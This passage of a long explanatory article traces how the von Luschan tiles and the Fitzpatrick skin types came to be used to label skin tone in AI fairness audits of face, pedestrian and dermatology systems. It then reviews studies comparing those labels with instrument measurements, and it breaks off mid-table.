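These positions can be reconciled. Von Luschan denied that colour was a good way to tell races apart, but he did not deny that races existed or that barriers between them should stay. Rossi finds it difficult to say whether he meant the tiles to record individual skin tones or to represent races. The fact that he made the tiles does not show that he thought they could identify a race, since someone who believes that the environment determines skin colour also has a reason to measure it accurately. Coon and others did not share his doubts and interpreted the numbers as signs of race.

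### Nazi Germany and South Africa

German anthropologists still had the tiles when the Nazis came to power. The Berlin firm Puhl & Wagner made one panel in 1926, two years after von Luschan's death. It belongs to the Institute for Human Genetics and Anthropology in Jena, and the Jewish Museum Berlin has exhibited it. According to the museum, explorers used such panels for "observations of living people" until the 1940s, so some use under Nazi rule is likely. But the museum describes no case in which an official used a tile number to classify someone or decide how to treat them.

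Matiasek documents what happened to von Luschan's photographs. In 1925 his widow gave the collection to the anthropologist Otto Reche, later a Nazi racial ideologist, for the University of Vienna. One photograph showed Kissilerobo, a ruler in what is now Uganda. Von Luschan had compared it with portraits on Egyptian mummies and suspected that the man's ancestors came from ancient Egypt. Under the Nazis, the portrait was used to illustrate a supposed link to the "Nordic race". Matiasek does not mention the tiles when discussing this use.

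There is less evidence from South Africa. The Centre for Curating the Archive's *Page 79 of the Curiosity CLXXV catalogue* describes a von Luschan chart associated with the University of Cape Town's anatomy division, whose present staff and students had forgotten it. The entry quotes a writer who connects the chart with the role of medicine and science in apartheid. The chart's presence at the university is consistent with such a role, but the entry does not record who used it, when, or on whom.

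### Why anthropologists gave up the tiles

According to CHISE, investigators using the tiles often gave different readings of the same person, and even people who used the scale considered this a problem. Anthropologists largely abandoned the tiles in the early 1950s, when they began taking reflectance spectrophotometers into the field. These instruments measure reflected light, so the observer no longer has to judge a match. In 1962 the anthropologist Stanley Garn listed coloured tiles among the things that new technology had replaced. *Unifying the spectrum*, a 2026 review of skin-tone scales, notes that nobody has produced the tiles for more than 70 years. Old sets remained in use for a while, and one of the studies Rossi lists, on Martinique, came out in 1963.

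Garn also thought that the new methods had freed anthropology from thinking in racial types. Hopman doubts that instruments did this on their own. She describes a recent genetic study that divided continuous spectrophotometer readings into three categories. Four volunteers sorted photographs of skin, without guidance, into "white", "intermediate" and "black", and the researchers then matched the readings to those groups. The boundaries between the categories therefore depended on the volunteers' ideas of who looks white or black.

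Modern researchers have gone back to the tiles because for some populations no other record exists. Swiatoniowski, Quillen and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing von Luschan skin color tiles and modern spectrophotometry*, wanted to make the old readings comparable with new ones, particularly for peoples who have since died out, been driven from their land or mixed with others. They measured 246 people with a broad range of skin colours on the forehead, the inner upper arm and the back of the hand, using both the tiles and a spectrophotometer. From these pairs they derived a formula that estimates the melanin index, an instrument's measure of pigment, from the tile number. It has this form, where *T* is the tile number and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the data:

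melanin index = a + bT + cT²

Because of the squared term, the tiles are not evenly spaced. Moving from tile *T* to the next one changes the estimated index by *b* + *c*(2*T* + 1), an amount that depends on the tile's position on the scale. A three-tile difference between two groups may therefore reflect a larger difference in pigment at one end of the scale than at the other.

It also means a researcher cannot exactly convert an old report that gives only a group's average. If two people match tiles 10 and 30, their average is tile 20, and 20² is 400, but the average of 10² and 30² is 500. Putting 20 into the formula would therefore give a result off by 100*c*. The researcher needs each person's tile number, or at least how widely the numbers were spread.

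*Correlation between skin color evaluation by skin color scale chart and narrowband* compared a von Luschan colour chart with a reflectance instrument at four places on the forearms of 52 people. The chart numbers had a correlation of 0.90 with the instrument's melanin readings and 0.86 with its redness readings. Nobody matched a number below 14, so these correlations don't cover the lightest third of the scale.

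These correlations are compatible with the complaints about disagreement. If one observer always picked a tile two numbers darker than another observer did, both sets of numbers would correlate equally well with an instrument, but the two observers would never agree on anyone's tile. Within one careful team, the tiles can measure skin colour well. But the 2013 formula cannot correct for a 1910 observer's habit of choosing darker tiles, and if that observer visited only one of two peoples, the habit would look like a difference between the two peoples.

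### The table that equates tiles with Fitzpatrick types

A table that assigns a range of tile numbers to each Fitzpatrick type has circulated online for years. In the older version, which CHISE reproduces, types II to V get seven tiles each and type VI gets only two, numbers 35 and 36. Someone probably mistook questionnaire scores for tile numbers, so the narrow range for type VI doesn't show that the scale itself has almost no room for very dark skin.

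CHISE cites a leaflet from ARPANSA, the Australian radiation agency that assigns skin types by a points questionnaire. The current questionnaire has ten questions worth up to 4 points each, so a person can score anything from 0 to 40. Its boundaries are the same as those in the older table:

| Fitzpatrick type | Questionnaire score | Tile numbers, older table | Tile numbers, newer table |
|---|---|---|---|
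| I | 0–6 | 0–6 | 1–5 |
| II | 7–13 | 7–13 | 6–10 |
| III | 14–20 | 14–20 | 11–15 |
| IV | 21–27 | 21–27 | 16–21 |
| V | 28–34 | 28–34 | 22–28 |
| VI | 35 or more | 35–36 | 29–36 |

The questionnaire does not mention von Luschan. The older table starts at 0, which is a possible score, but there is no tile 0. On the questionnaire, type VI covers six scores, 35 to 40, nearly as many as any other type. Whoever copied the ranges seems to have stopped at 36 because there are 36 tiles, which left type VI with two. A copy of Wikipedia's Fitzpatrick article on ShadowWiki labels the numbers "scores" in a list meant to show von Luschan's categories. CHISE also cites a page of a 2010 textbook, *Human Evolutionary Biology*, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if a real comparison of tiles and skin types had produced all the questionnaire's boundaries.

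Treating the scores as tile numbers has odd results. One question gives 0 points if the person last exposed their skin to the sun or a tanning bed more than three months ago, and 4 if they did so in the last day. Someone who scored 20 after avoiding the sun all winter would score 24 after one afternoon outdoors if their other answers stayed the same. On the older table, that would move them from tile 20 to tile 24 and from type III to type IV, although the skin under their arm would still match the same tile.

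The newer version, in Wikipedia's current article, gives type VI eight tiles. It moves 21 of the 36 tiles to a darker type and none to a lighter one. Tile 30, for instance, moves from type V to type VI. The article describes no measurements that would justify the new boundaries, so they may be no better founded than the old ones.

Better boundaries would not solve the problem, because any such table would have to give the same type to the two women who match the same tile but burn and tan differently.

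## Apparent skin tone: how Fitzpatrick's types became labels for photographs

Doctors had used Fitzpatrick's types for more than forty years before anyone applied them to photographs to test a computer program. According to Howard and colleagues, the first such test was *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which examined three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a picture of the face. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the programs made more mistakes on darker faces, and the most on those of darker women.

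### Why skin type and not race

Buolamwini and Gebru had two objections to sorting photographs by race. People who count as Black in the United States have skin of many shades, so a test on lighter-skinned Black people would reveal little about how a program handles darker-skinned people. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time within them. Another reason they looked at skin was that default camera settings tend to expose lighter skin better, and software has more trouble with a badly exposed face.

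"Gender Shades" used Fitzpatrick's scale because of its scientific origins and its standing among dermatologists. The paper acknowledged that the scale is skewed towards lighter skin, since three of its six types can describe people seen as white, and called the remaining types fairly coarse for everyone else.

Gender Shades first applied the scale to two existing collections of faces. One author assigned a type to one photograph of each of the 500 public figures in IJB-A, a US government set, and of 2,194 people in Adience, a set for testing gender and age classifiers. Types I to III made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker women were only 4.4% of IJB-A, or 22 people, so a program could have got all of them wrong and still scored over 95% on the set.

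### Six parliaments

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament on government websites. They chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic countries (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) because these had a high share of women in parliament and populations near opposite ends of the range of skin colour.

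Three annotators, including the authors, labelled each portrait with a gender and a Fitzpatrick type, and a surgical dermatologist decided the final type. They worked from the pictures, without asking the politicians how their skin burned or tanned.

The authors then merged the six types into two groups, "lighter" (types I to III) and "darker" (types IV to VI). They expected some labels to be one type off, because they had neither questionnaire answers nor instrument readings. Such an error puts someone in the wrong group only if it confuses types III and IV, and the authors chose the countries to keep the two groups well apart.

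That choice largely tied skin tone to continent. About 570 of the 589 darker-skinned politicians sat in African parliaments, and about 590 of the 681 lighter-skinned ones sat in European parliaments. The European portraits also tended to be sharper and to vary less in pose, so a program that did worse on poor pictures could have appeared to do worse on dark skin.

### What the three programs got wrong

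The table gives the share of each group whose gender each program got wrong in spring 2017.

| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker women made up 21.3% of the politicians but at least 61% of each program's errors. The results for men were less uniform. Face++, from a Chinese company, did as well on darker men as on lighter men, so skin group alone does not predict its errors.

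To check whether picture quality explained the gaps, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately. Its portraits were consistent in pose and lighting, and its parliament had 91 lighter and 346 darker members. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter women, but if the program had misclassified them as often as darker women, the chance that it would get them all right was less than one in a thousand. They concluded that differences between the countries' pictures could not fully account for the gaps, though they allowed that darker skin might go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

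### The vendors' second test

The three companies received the results in December 2017, and all had released new versions by the following summer. A follow-up audit in August 2018 tested the programs on the same portraits. The difference in error rate between a program's worst and best groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. The follow-up also tested programs from two companies not in the first audit. Amazon's misjudged 31.4% of darker women and Kairos's 22.5%, and neither misjudged any lighter men.

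IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women in its own version of the test, while the follow-up found 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers its program gave with more than 99% confidence.

The companies did not have the portraits, but the 2018 paper contained enough detail for anyone to rebuild the collection. They could therefore have tuned their programs to those politicians' faces, so a better score on the portraits doesn't guarantee a better score on other faces. Still, the speed of the change suggests that the earlier errors were not an unavoidable effect of photographing dark skin.

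### Is a type judged from a photograph a Fitzpatrick type?

Buolamwini and Gebru used Fitzpatrick's six numbers without his questions. Howard and colleagues object that the result is no longer his scale. They write that medicine has two accepted ways to find a person's type, either having the person answer the questions or having an expert assess them face to face, and labelling an old photograph is neither. They argue that anyone who changes a scale's categories, or how people are placed in them, has made a new scale and has to validate it separately.

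The critics are right on this point. The fair-skinned Dane who rarely burns is type IV by Fitzpatrick's questions, which would put him in the "darker" group, though no one would put him there from a photograph. Gender Shades labelled people by apparent skin tone, so a reader who took its labels to show how easily those people burn would be misled.

Using the wrong name for the labels does not invalidate the audit. It was designed to separate lighter from darker faces, and answers about sunburn would have made that harder. Sorting faces into two groups also needs much less precision than sorting them into six types. Random mistakes between types III and IV would have narrowed the gaps in the table, as random mislabelling did in the example of the 1,000 photographs, so they are a poor explanation for gaps this wide.

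This defence is strongest for a set of Senegalese and Icelandic politicians, few of whom fall near the line between the two groups. It gets weaker as more people fall near that line. Using only two groups also hides differences within each. A program that worked on type IV and failed on type VI would get a single middling score for "darker" faces.

### Pedestrians

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern applied the same division to pedestrians in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), the year after Gender Shades. They asked whether pedestrian detectors work equally well for both groups, using BDD100K, a collection of images from cars driving in New York and the San Francisco area.

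The researchers paid online workers to look at cropped pictures of pedestrians and choose "types 1–3", "types 4–6", "cannot tell" or "not a person", so the workers never assigned an individual type. In a first trial, even the same annotator gave different answers about the same picture at different times, largely because many crops were tiny. The researchers then kept only crops of at least 10,000 pixels. For the larger training set, three workers judged each crop, and a label counted if two agreed. The researchers labelled the smaller test set themselves and found 387 lighter and 100 darker pedestrians.

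A detector draws a box around each person it finds. To score a box, researchers divide the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. A loose standard counts an overlap of 50% as a detection, while a strict one requires 75%. Wilson and colleagues ran eight detectors and reported average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses people or raises false alarms. The detectors averaged 67.1 for lighter pedestrians and 55.9 for darker ones on the strict standard, and 92.0 and 91.4 on the loose one. They found both groups about equally well but placed their boxes less accurately around darker people.

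Even the strict result is uncertain. The researchers estimated that a detector's score on 100 darker pedestrians could be off by 17 points through chance, which is more than the gap itself. They calculated that confirming a true gap of five points would take about 4,000 darker and 12,000 lighter pedestrians. In support of their result, they noted that the gap also appeared with the larger training set and under many training settings. But they tested all eight detectors on the same 100 people, so the agreement between detectors is weaker evidence than it seems.

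Later work has not found that detectors miss darker pedestrians more often. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 3,513 pedestrians from BDD100K, evidently using the labels from Wilson's workers, since the numbers in each group are identical. On average, the detectors missed 30.15% of lighter and 29.71% of darker pedestrians, a difference that was not statistically significant. Three detectors missed lighter pedestrians significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 percentage points. The difference by age was much larger, with a miss rate 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults.

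These results do not contradict the earlier ones, because Li and colleagues used the 50% standard, and Wilson and colleagues had also found almost no gap at that standard. Neither study tested how much the exact position of the box matters for braking, which partly determines whether a car endangers darker-skinned pedestrians. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) labelled people with Monk's ten tones instead. Its detector did better on the three darkest tones than on the three lightest by every measure except its confidence in correct detections.

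### Skin disease

Dermatologists already use Fitzpatrick's types, but few collections of skin-disease images record them. Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2024), in *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets*, found the type in only 3 of 54 public datasets. Auditors of programs that recognise skin disease have therefore kept returning to the same few datasets.

The largest of the three is Fitzpatrick17k, which has 16,577 pictures of 114 conditions from two online atlases. Non-dermatologists appear to have assigned its skin types, although Alipour and colleagues say dermatologists did. *CIRCLe* (2022), which used the dataset to train a fairer classifier, describes the annotators as non-dermatologists. *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022) says that two to five workers from Scale AI, a labelling company, labelled each picture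 and that the company combined their answers into a consensus. Like the labellers of Gender Shades, these workers had only a photograph, often of diseased skin without a face.

Tests on the dataset have revealed large failures. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that two medical AI models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, performed worst on skin type VI, scoring 28.1% and 9.8% respectively. However, only 635 of the dataset's pictures are labelled type VI, and a test restricted to common diseases and clear images uses even fewer.

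Researchers have since found faults in the pictures and the labels. According to *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024), two dermatologists checked the diagnoses of 504 images when the dataset was made. They judged 3.4% mislabelled and only 69% clearly diagnostic of the disease named. The 3.4% refers only to disease labels, though it is sometimes quoted as if it covered skin types too.

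The collection also contains many near-duplicates and inconsistent skin-type labels. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) removed the duplicates and kept 11,394 pictures, about two-thirds of the total. In the part of the dataset it studied most closely, this cut the number of light-skinned images by 23% and the number of dark-skinned ones by 43%, from 424 to 242. An audit of the original files would therefore rest on much less evidence about dark skin than its sample size implies. Removing duplicates does not correct the skin-type labels, so the study repeated part of its analysis with a second set of labels from another company.

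A smaller collection, Diverse Dermatology Images, has 656 pictures of skin lesions. According to *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), a biopsy confirmed whether each lesion was cancerous, and the images are grouped into types I–II, III–IV and V–VI. The dataset's creators tested existing algorithms on it in *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021). The algorithms did worse than in their developers' own tests, and both dark skin and uncommon diseases contributed to the drop.

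Later research has tried to separate the two causes. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) finds a small effect of skin tone in the same images and asks whether the mix of diseases matters more when an algorithm is used in a new clinic. It cites Rikhye and colleagues' study of a remote diagnosis system, in which patients' conditions, rather than their demographic group, accounted for the differences in error.

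### Casual Conversations and model cards

Meta's Casual Conversations is a collection of videos for testing whether AI systems work equally well for different people. Alipour and colleagues describe it as covering seven countries and having labels on both the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales, but note that its makers did not report how diverse its skin types were. Matias and colleagues later found that its second version included few people at the lightest Monk tone or at any of the five darkest. An auditor who used it would therefore have the least evidence about the people AI systems are most likely to serve badly. Its licence also forbids developers to train models on it, so they cannot use it to fix the problems they find.

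Howard and colleagues mention a proposal to make Fitzpatrick type a common benchmark for model cards, the short documents that developers publish with a model to state what it is for and how well it performs for different groups. If two companies each published an error rate for "types IV to VI", customers could compare the rates fairly only if both companies had labelled their test images in the same way.

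### Fifty papers and their labels

Computer-vision researchers have seldom described their labelling well enough to allow such comparisons. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine explained the labelling process in detail, analysed how uncertain the labels were and reported how many people fell in each category.

Of the other 41 studies, 34 did not analyse uncertainty, ten did not describe the process, eight did not name the scale and seven did not make clear who did the labelling. Barrett and colleagues count Wilson's pedestrian study among the nine. They place Gender Shades among the 41, presumably because it names its labellers and its scale but does not report how often the labellers agreed.

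Four papers used racial words as skin-tone categories. One had a category called "Asian-skin", another sorted people into "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks", and a third used "Black", "South Asian", "Northern Asian" and "White". The third paper's researchers argued that people from the same region have similar enough skin tones for this to work. Del Bino and colleagues review evidence against this, including measurements from India and Thailand that range from light to dark. Buolamwini and Gebru had used skin tone instead of race because race was too variable a label for photographs, and these papers reintroduced that problem.

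Many of the 50 papers that cited Fitzpatrick's scale did not use its six types. Some had people sort images into "lighter" and "darker", and others made up categories such as "fair", "medium" and "brown". About a fifth of the papers left the labelling to software, which usually computed the individual typology angle from the pixels and sorted the results into classes.

### The scales in use now

None of these face, pedestrian or dermatology audits used von Luschan's tiles. The methods Barrett and colleagues describe are Fitzpatrick's types, the typology angle and home-made categories. To use von Luschan's scale, an auditor would have to compare a picture on a screen with glass tiles that are no longer made, or with a digital copy whose colours depend on the screen.

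In 2025 and 2026, the choice of scale has depended largely on the field. Tests of dermatology software, including the studies of SkinGPT-R1 and of annotation patterns, still group people by Fitzpatrick type because the available datasets have those labels. Research on faces is moving to Monk's ten tones, according to Matias and colleagues. Researchers who can examine people directly can work without visual labels, as Martin and colleagues did with intensive care patients.

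AI models have also begun to do the labelling. In *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, Goyal, Adio and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o assign Fitzpatrick types to figures from 14 surgical journals. Of the 2,025 figures that showed skin, the model labelled 65.6% as type I or II and only 4.8% as type V or VI. The researchers instructed the model, which had only the image, to judge the patient's underlying pigment instead of the tone visible in the image.

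They compared GPT-4o's answers with a dermatologist's on 129 figures. The answers matched exactly for 45.7% of the figures and were within one type of each other for 90.7%. Merging the six types into light, medium and dark raised exact agreement to 67.4%. But 81% of those figures showed light skin, so labelling every figure light would have matched the dermatologist more often than GPT-4o did.

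## Accuracy: whether the labels match measured skin colour

Goyal and colleagues judged GPT-4o by its agreement with a dermatologist, but such agreement shows only that two judgements match. To check whether a label matches a person's skin colour, researchers have to measure the skin. Howard and colleagues did this with people who had come to test face recognition systems. Clinical researchers have since made similar comparisons with more scales and a wider mix of people.

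### Type, race and lightness in 345 people

In May 2019 Howard and colleagues studied 345 volunteers at the Maryland Test Facility, a laboratory affiliated with the US Department of Homeland Security; 181 described themselves as Black or African American and 164 as white. Staff took colorimeter readings from both cheekbones, and each volunteer chose one of six descriptions of their skin type on a paper form. The choices ran from "highly sensitive, always burns, never tans" (type I) to "sun insensitive, never burns, deeply pigmented" (type VI).

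The researchers used Kendall's tau, a correlation based on pairs of people, to measure how well type and race each predicted skin lightness. For type, tau is 1 if the person with the higher type has the darker skin in every pair, and 0 if this holds for as many pairs as it fails. Tau was 0.51 for type and 0.68 for race, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Ticking "Black" or "white" on a form therefore predicted the colorimeter reading better than choosing among six skin types.

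Race's tau was close to the highest it could have been. On the usual formula, tau for a variable with only two values cannot exceed about 0.71 when the groups are this size, because everyone within a group is tied. Similarly, in a statistical model, race alone accounted for 72% of the variation in lightness and type alone for 48%. Together they accounted for 77%, so type explained less than a fifth of the variation that race left unexplained.

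### Within one racial group

Among people of the same race, the correlation between type and lightness fell to 0.23. This means that when two Black volunteers chose different types, the one with the higher type was darker in roughly six cases out of ten, compared with the five expected by chance.

The overall correlation of 0.51 came mostly from differences between the groups. Black volunteers chose type VI most often and white volunteers type III, and Black volunteers had darker skin on average. These differences alone would produce a substantial correlation, even if nobody's answer reflected how dark they were compared with others of their own race.

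Part of the drop to 0.23 occurs because skin lightness varies less within one race than across the whole sample, and correlations shrink when the range narrows. For example, height predicts weight better among schoolchildren of all ages than among ten-year-olds, even when both groups are measured equally accurately.

A narrower range does not explain why volunteers of different races who chose the same type still had different skin colours. Across the whole sample, using a lightness cutoff of 52 to separate Black from white volunteers misclassified about 10% of each group. The same cutoff worked about as well or better among volunteers who chose the same type. For example, race was still a good guide to which of two type III volunteers had darker skin.

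Sommers and colleagues found the same pattern two years earlier in their 446 women, measuring skin on the inner upper arm, away from the sun. The correlation between type and L* was −0.77 overall (negative because higher types have lower lightness), −0.48 among white women and −0.23 among Black women. Type accounted for about 60% of the variation in lightness in the whole sample but only 5% among Black women. These are ordinary correlations, so they cannot be compared directly with values of tau. The descriptions Sommers and colleagues read out also named colours, such as "moderate brown", so the weak result does not come only from asking about sunburn.

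Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type over race because Black Americans have skin of many shades, but self-reported skin type is a poor way to tell those shades apart.

### The same face in different photographs

Howard and colleagues also tested whether software could estimate a person's skin colour from photographs. They had about 18 pictures of each volunteer, some from nine cameras on the day of the colorimeter reading and others from visits over the previous one to five years. All were taken in the same building under standard office lighting. The software picked out the skin on the face, averaged its colour and converted the result to L*.

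The lightest and darkest pictures of the same person differed by an average of 38 units for Black volunteers and 39 for white ones, while the averages of the two groups differed by 13 units. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it compares each person's most extreme pictures with group averages. If the values followed a bell curve, a range of 38 units over 18 pictures would put a typical picture about ten units from that person's average, which is still most of the difference between the groups.

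The researchers then looked at how closely lightness in the pictures matched the colorimeter as they controlled more of the conditions:

| Pictures | Correlation with the colorimeter |
|---|---|
| Various cameras and days, same room | 0.45 |
| Various cameras on one day, adjusted for each camera's average | 0.78 |
| One camera, adjusted for the lightness of a grey background | 0.92 |

A correlation of 0.45 means the pictures captured about a fifth of the variation in measured lightness, and 0.92 means they captured about 85%. Controlling for the camera brought the largest single improvement. Auditors who collect photographs from the web seldom know which camera took them, and the lighting also varies. Measurement errors like these can mislead an audit about causes. In a simulation by Howard and colleagues, they made race appear to cause a difference that came from lightness.

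Photographs can give a good estimate of skin colour if the photographer plans for it, for example by using an inexpensive grey background. This method doesn't work for existing photographs taken without one.

### What the Maryland study did not test

Howard and colleagues conclude that nobody should use Fitzpatrick types to evaluate computer vision. Their volunteers rated their own skin, so the data support this conclusion for self-reported types. But most audits use types that someone else assigned from a picture, and in this study only software judged the photographs. A human labeller might do better than the software by allowing for dim lighting, or worse by guessing from the person's race, which Cook and colleagues later found to affect such judgements.

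The volunteers also answered only one published version of the question. They all came to one site and belonged to two racial groups that differ widely in average skin colour, which made race an unusually good predictor of lightness. In a sample from India or Brazil, which the study did not test, race might predict lightness much less well, and Fitzpatrick type could then compare more favourably.

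### Observers with a colour chart

Clinical researchers have since tested labels that observers assign by eye. In the largest of these studies, *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts* (Lipnick, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covered 789 adults in San Francisco, 637 of them intensive care patients and 152 healthy volunteers. Research coordinators compared each person's skin with printed colours, and a spectrophotometer measured its colour. One coordinator rated each patient under fluorescent ceiling lights. Two rated each volunteer under a daylight lamp, and a third settled disagreements.

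Fitzpatrick's scale has no official colours, so two research teams that both report using a Fitzpatrick chart may have used quite different colours. Lipnick and colleagues printed a six-colour version they found online. Their "perceived Fitzpatrick" ratings resemble the labels in an audit, except that the coordinators saw each person directly. In *Skin Tone and Medical Devices*, a talk for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Monk argues that the colours on such charts are too dark for many light-skinned people and too light for many dark-skinned ones. The San Francisco chart did not have that fault. Its lightness values (L*) ran from 86 to 16, nearly as wide a range as the 94 to 15 of Monk's own scale.

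The coordinators put 26% of people in Fitzpatrick types V and VI, and matched 16% to one of Monk's three darkest tones. Spectrophotometer readings showed that 14% had dark skin, defined as an individual typology angle (ITA) below −30 degrees. By this measure, 51% of the people in types V and VI had dark skin, compared with 77% of those matched to Monk's three darkest tones. A company that tested a device on people of types V and VI could therefore believe it had included about twice as many people with dark skin as it had.

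Much of the Monk scale's advantage here depends on the researchers' decision to group type V with type VI, which brought in lighter people. (Monk is one of the study's authors.) Type VI alone covered 16% of people, the same share as Monk's three darkest tones, and nearly three-quarters of the people in type VI had an angle below −30 degrees. The −30 degree boundary is also debatable, because it comes from work mostly on light-skinned people. About half of the people below it were also below −50 degrees, and Lipnick and colleagues propose a separate "very dark" class for them.

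They also tested von Luschan's scale, but only on the patients, and using a version printed on paper instead of glass. Ten pairs of neighbouring colours had a Delta E below 2, which the researchers treated as too small a difference to see. The darkest tile had an L* of 29, almost twice as light as the darkest colours on the other two charts. Using this scale, the coordinators classed 19% of the patients as dark. Paper copies may not reproduce the original glass colours, but anyone using the scale now is likely to have a copy. Because some of the 36 colours are indistinguishable, an exact tile number suggests more precision than the observer has.

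A Rotterdam study, *Raising the standard for skin tone labels*, found a smaller difference between Monk's scale and Fitzpatrick's. Diamantidis, Ingvar and colleagues measured skin colour on the back of the forearm in 517 adults at dermatology clinics, who came from 44 countries of birth. One of three trained investigators rated each participant, and the participants also rated themselves. Monk's tones correlated more strongly with the measurements than Fitzpatrick's types did, especially in the self-ratings. But among people given the same label, the measured angle had a standard deviation of 11.8 degrees on Monk's scale and 13.7 on Fitzpatrick's. That improvement of about two degrees is modest, since Monk's ten categories should be narrower than Fitzpatrick's six.

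Merging Monk's tones into broader groups did not remove the overlap in measured colour. The FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters uses three groups: tones 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. Diamantidis and colleagues found that 67% of the middle group overlapped with the lightest group and 63% with the darkest.

### Types from questions about the sun

Studies that assign types by questionnaire reach conflicting conclusions. *Are you represented?*, a preprint on 87 volunteers, reports that spectrophotometer readings correlated poorly with the Fitzpatrick questionnaire but well with the Pantone SkinTone Guide, a set of more than a hundred colour swatches. *Individual Typology Angle and Fitzpatrick Skin Phototypes are Not Equivalent in Photodermatology* (2022) also found a poor correlation between Fitzpatrick types and ITA classes. It warns researchers against treating the two as synonyms, as the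 dietary supplement trial did, just because both have six categories.

Canada's National Research Council got a much better result. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people for their Fitzpatrick type and measured their foreheads with two instruments. Self-reported type correlated with the measured angles at −0.88 and −0.82. The types the experimenters chose agreed closely with the self-reports.

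Recruitment probably explains much of this. After a first round, the researchers specifically invited people with very light or very dark skin, which widens the range of skin colours and so raises the correlation. Limiting a sample to one racial group has the opposite effect. The researchers also let people choose half-steps such as 2.5. They did not record ancestry, so nobody can check whether the correlation would hold among people of similar background.

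For *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (2025), Weir, Li and colleagues recruited 64 patients in New York, with 10 to 12 of each Fitzpatrick type. Dermatologists assigned the types by asking patients how their skin would react to an hour in the sun without sunscreen. Two raters matched skin at up to 24 places on each patient's body to Monk tones and Pantone swatches, and 47 patients also had colorimeter readings.

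The researchers plotted the readings by lightness and yellowness and checked whether readings with the same label clustered together. They used an index that rises when readings within a category are spread out or when categories are close to each other, so lower scores are better. Monk's scale scored 2.7, Pantone's 7.6 and Fitzpatrick's 10.6. None of the three did well on another index, because a typical reading was about as close to a neighbouring category as to its own.

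The comparison was somewhat unfair to Fitzpatrick's scale because each patient had a single type for the whole body, from forehead to sole, whereas the raters chose a Monk tone for each body site. When Weir and colleagues analysed the sites separately, Fitzpatrick's types still did worst at most sites on the first index, but Pantone's swatches did worst on the second.

### Labels from pictures of patients

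The New York study also comes closest to testing how datasets of skin disease get their labels. In it, 1,327 people, many of them medical students, used a mobile app to assign Fitzpatrick types to close-up pictures of 618 moles and other marks. They first took a tutorial with practice questions, and the app counted answers only from users who had stayed accurate enough. The majority's answer matched the dermatologist's type for 55.8% of the pictures. The match rate was 79.6% for type VI and 74.2% for type I, but only 46.3% for type II and 36.1% for type IV. Some mismatches were not the labellers' fault, because the dermatologists had asked about burning and tanning, which a picture does not show.

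Lighting affected Monk labels too. One rater labelled the patients in person and, at least four weeks later, from photographs of their whole bodies. In photographs taken under ordinary white light, the rater chose tones on average 0.7 of a step lighter than in person. In those taken under polarised light, which cuts glare, the tones were 0.15 of a step darker.

Software agreed with the colorimeter less than people did. Weir and colleagues computed the typology angle from the pixels of the close-ups and compared it with the colorimeter's measurement. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.19, where 1 is perfect, depending on how the camera lit the skin. Some of the papers that Barrett and colleagues reviewed had used this method to label skin tone.

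### When two instruments disagree

All these tests assume that the instrument's reading is correct. In the Canadian study, individual typology angles (ITA) from a Delfin colorimeter and a cheaper Nix spectrophotometer differed by an average of 36 degrees, more than the width of most ITA classes. One participant who reported type I, the palest, had an angle of −32 degrees on the Nix, which counts as dark. Two people had angles below −50 degrees on the Delfin, compared with nine on the Nix.

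The Nix readings are probably the wrong ones. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues cite other researchers who also got unexpectedly dark readings from it, while Lipnick and colleagues found that the Delfin agreed well with a laboratory-grade spectrophotometer. Both Canadian instruments ranked people in much the same order (correlation 0.91), so the choice of instrument should not much affect a finding that type correlates weakly with lightness within a racial group. It does affect the share of people who count as "dark", because an instrument that reads everyone 36 degrees too low moves many of them across the boundary.

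### Separating the lightest people from the darkest

Defenders of the Fitzpatrick scale can accept most of this and still argue that a two-group audit like Gender Shades doesn't need fine grades. Two of the studies report measurements for each type, so that defence can be tested. In Sommers and colleagues' study, women rated themselves, while in Lipnick and colleagues' study, coordinators rated participants using a colour chart.

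| Type | Self-rated: average L* (standard deviation) | Observer-rated: ITA of the middle half | Observer-rated: full range of ITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 68.0 (2.5) | 37° to 49° | 21° to 59° |
| II | 65.1 (6.0) | 29° to 41° | 2° to 62° |
| III | 60.3 (8.5) | 16° to 30° | −32° to 49° |
| IV | 57.3 (10.1) | 3° to 19° | −52° to 45° |
| V | 51.1 (8.6) | −22° to −2° | −68° to 21° |
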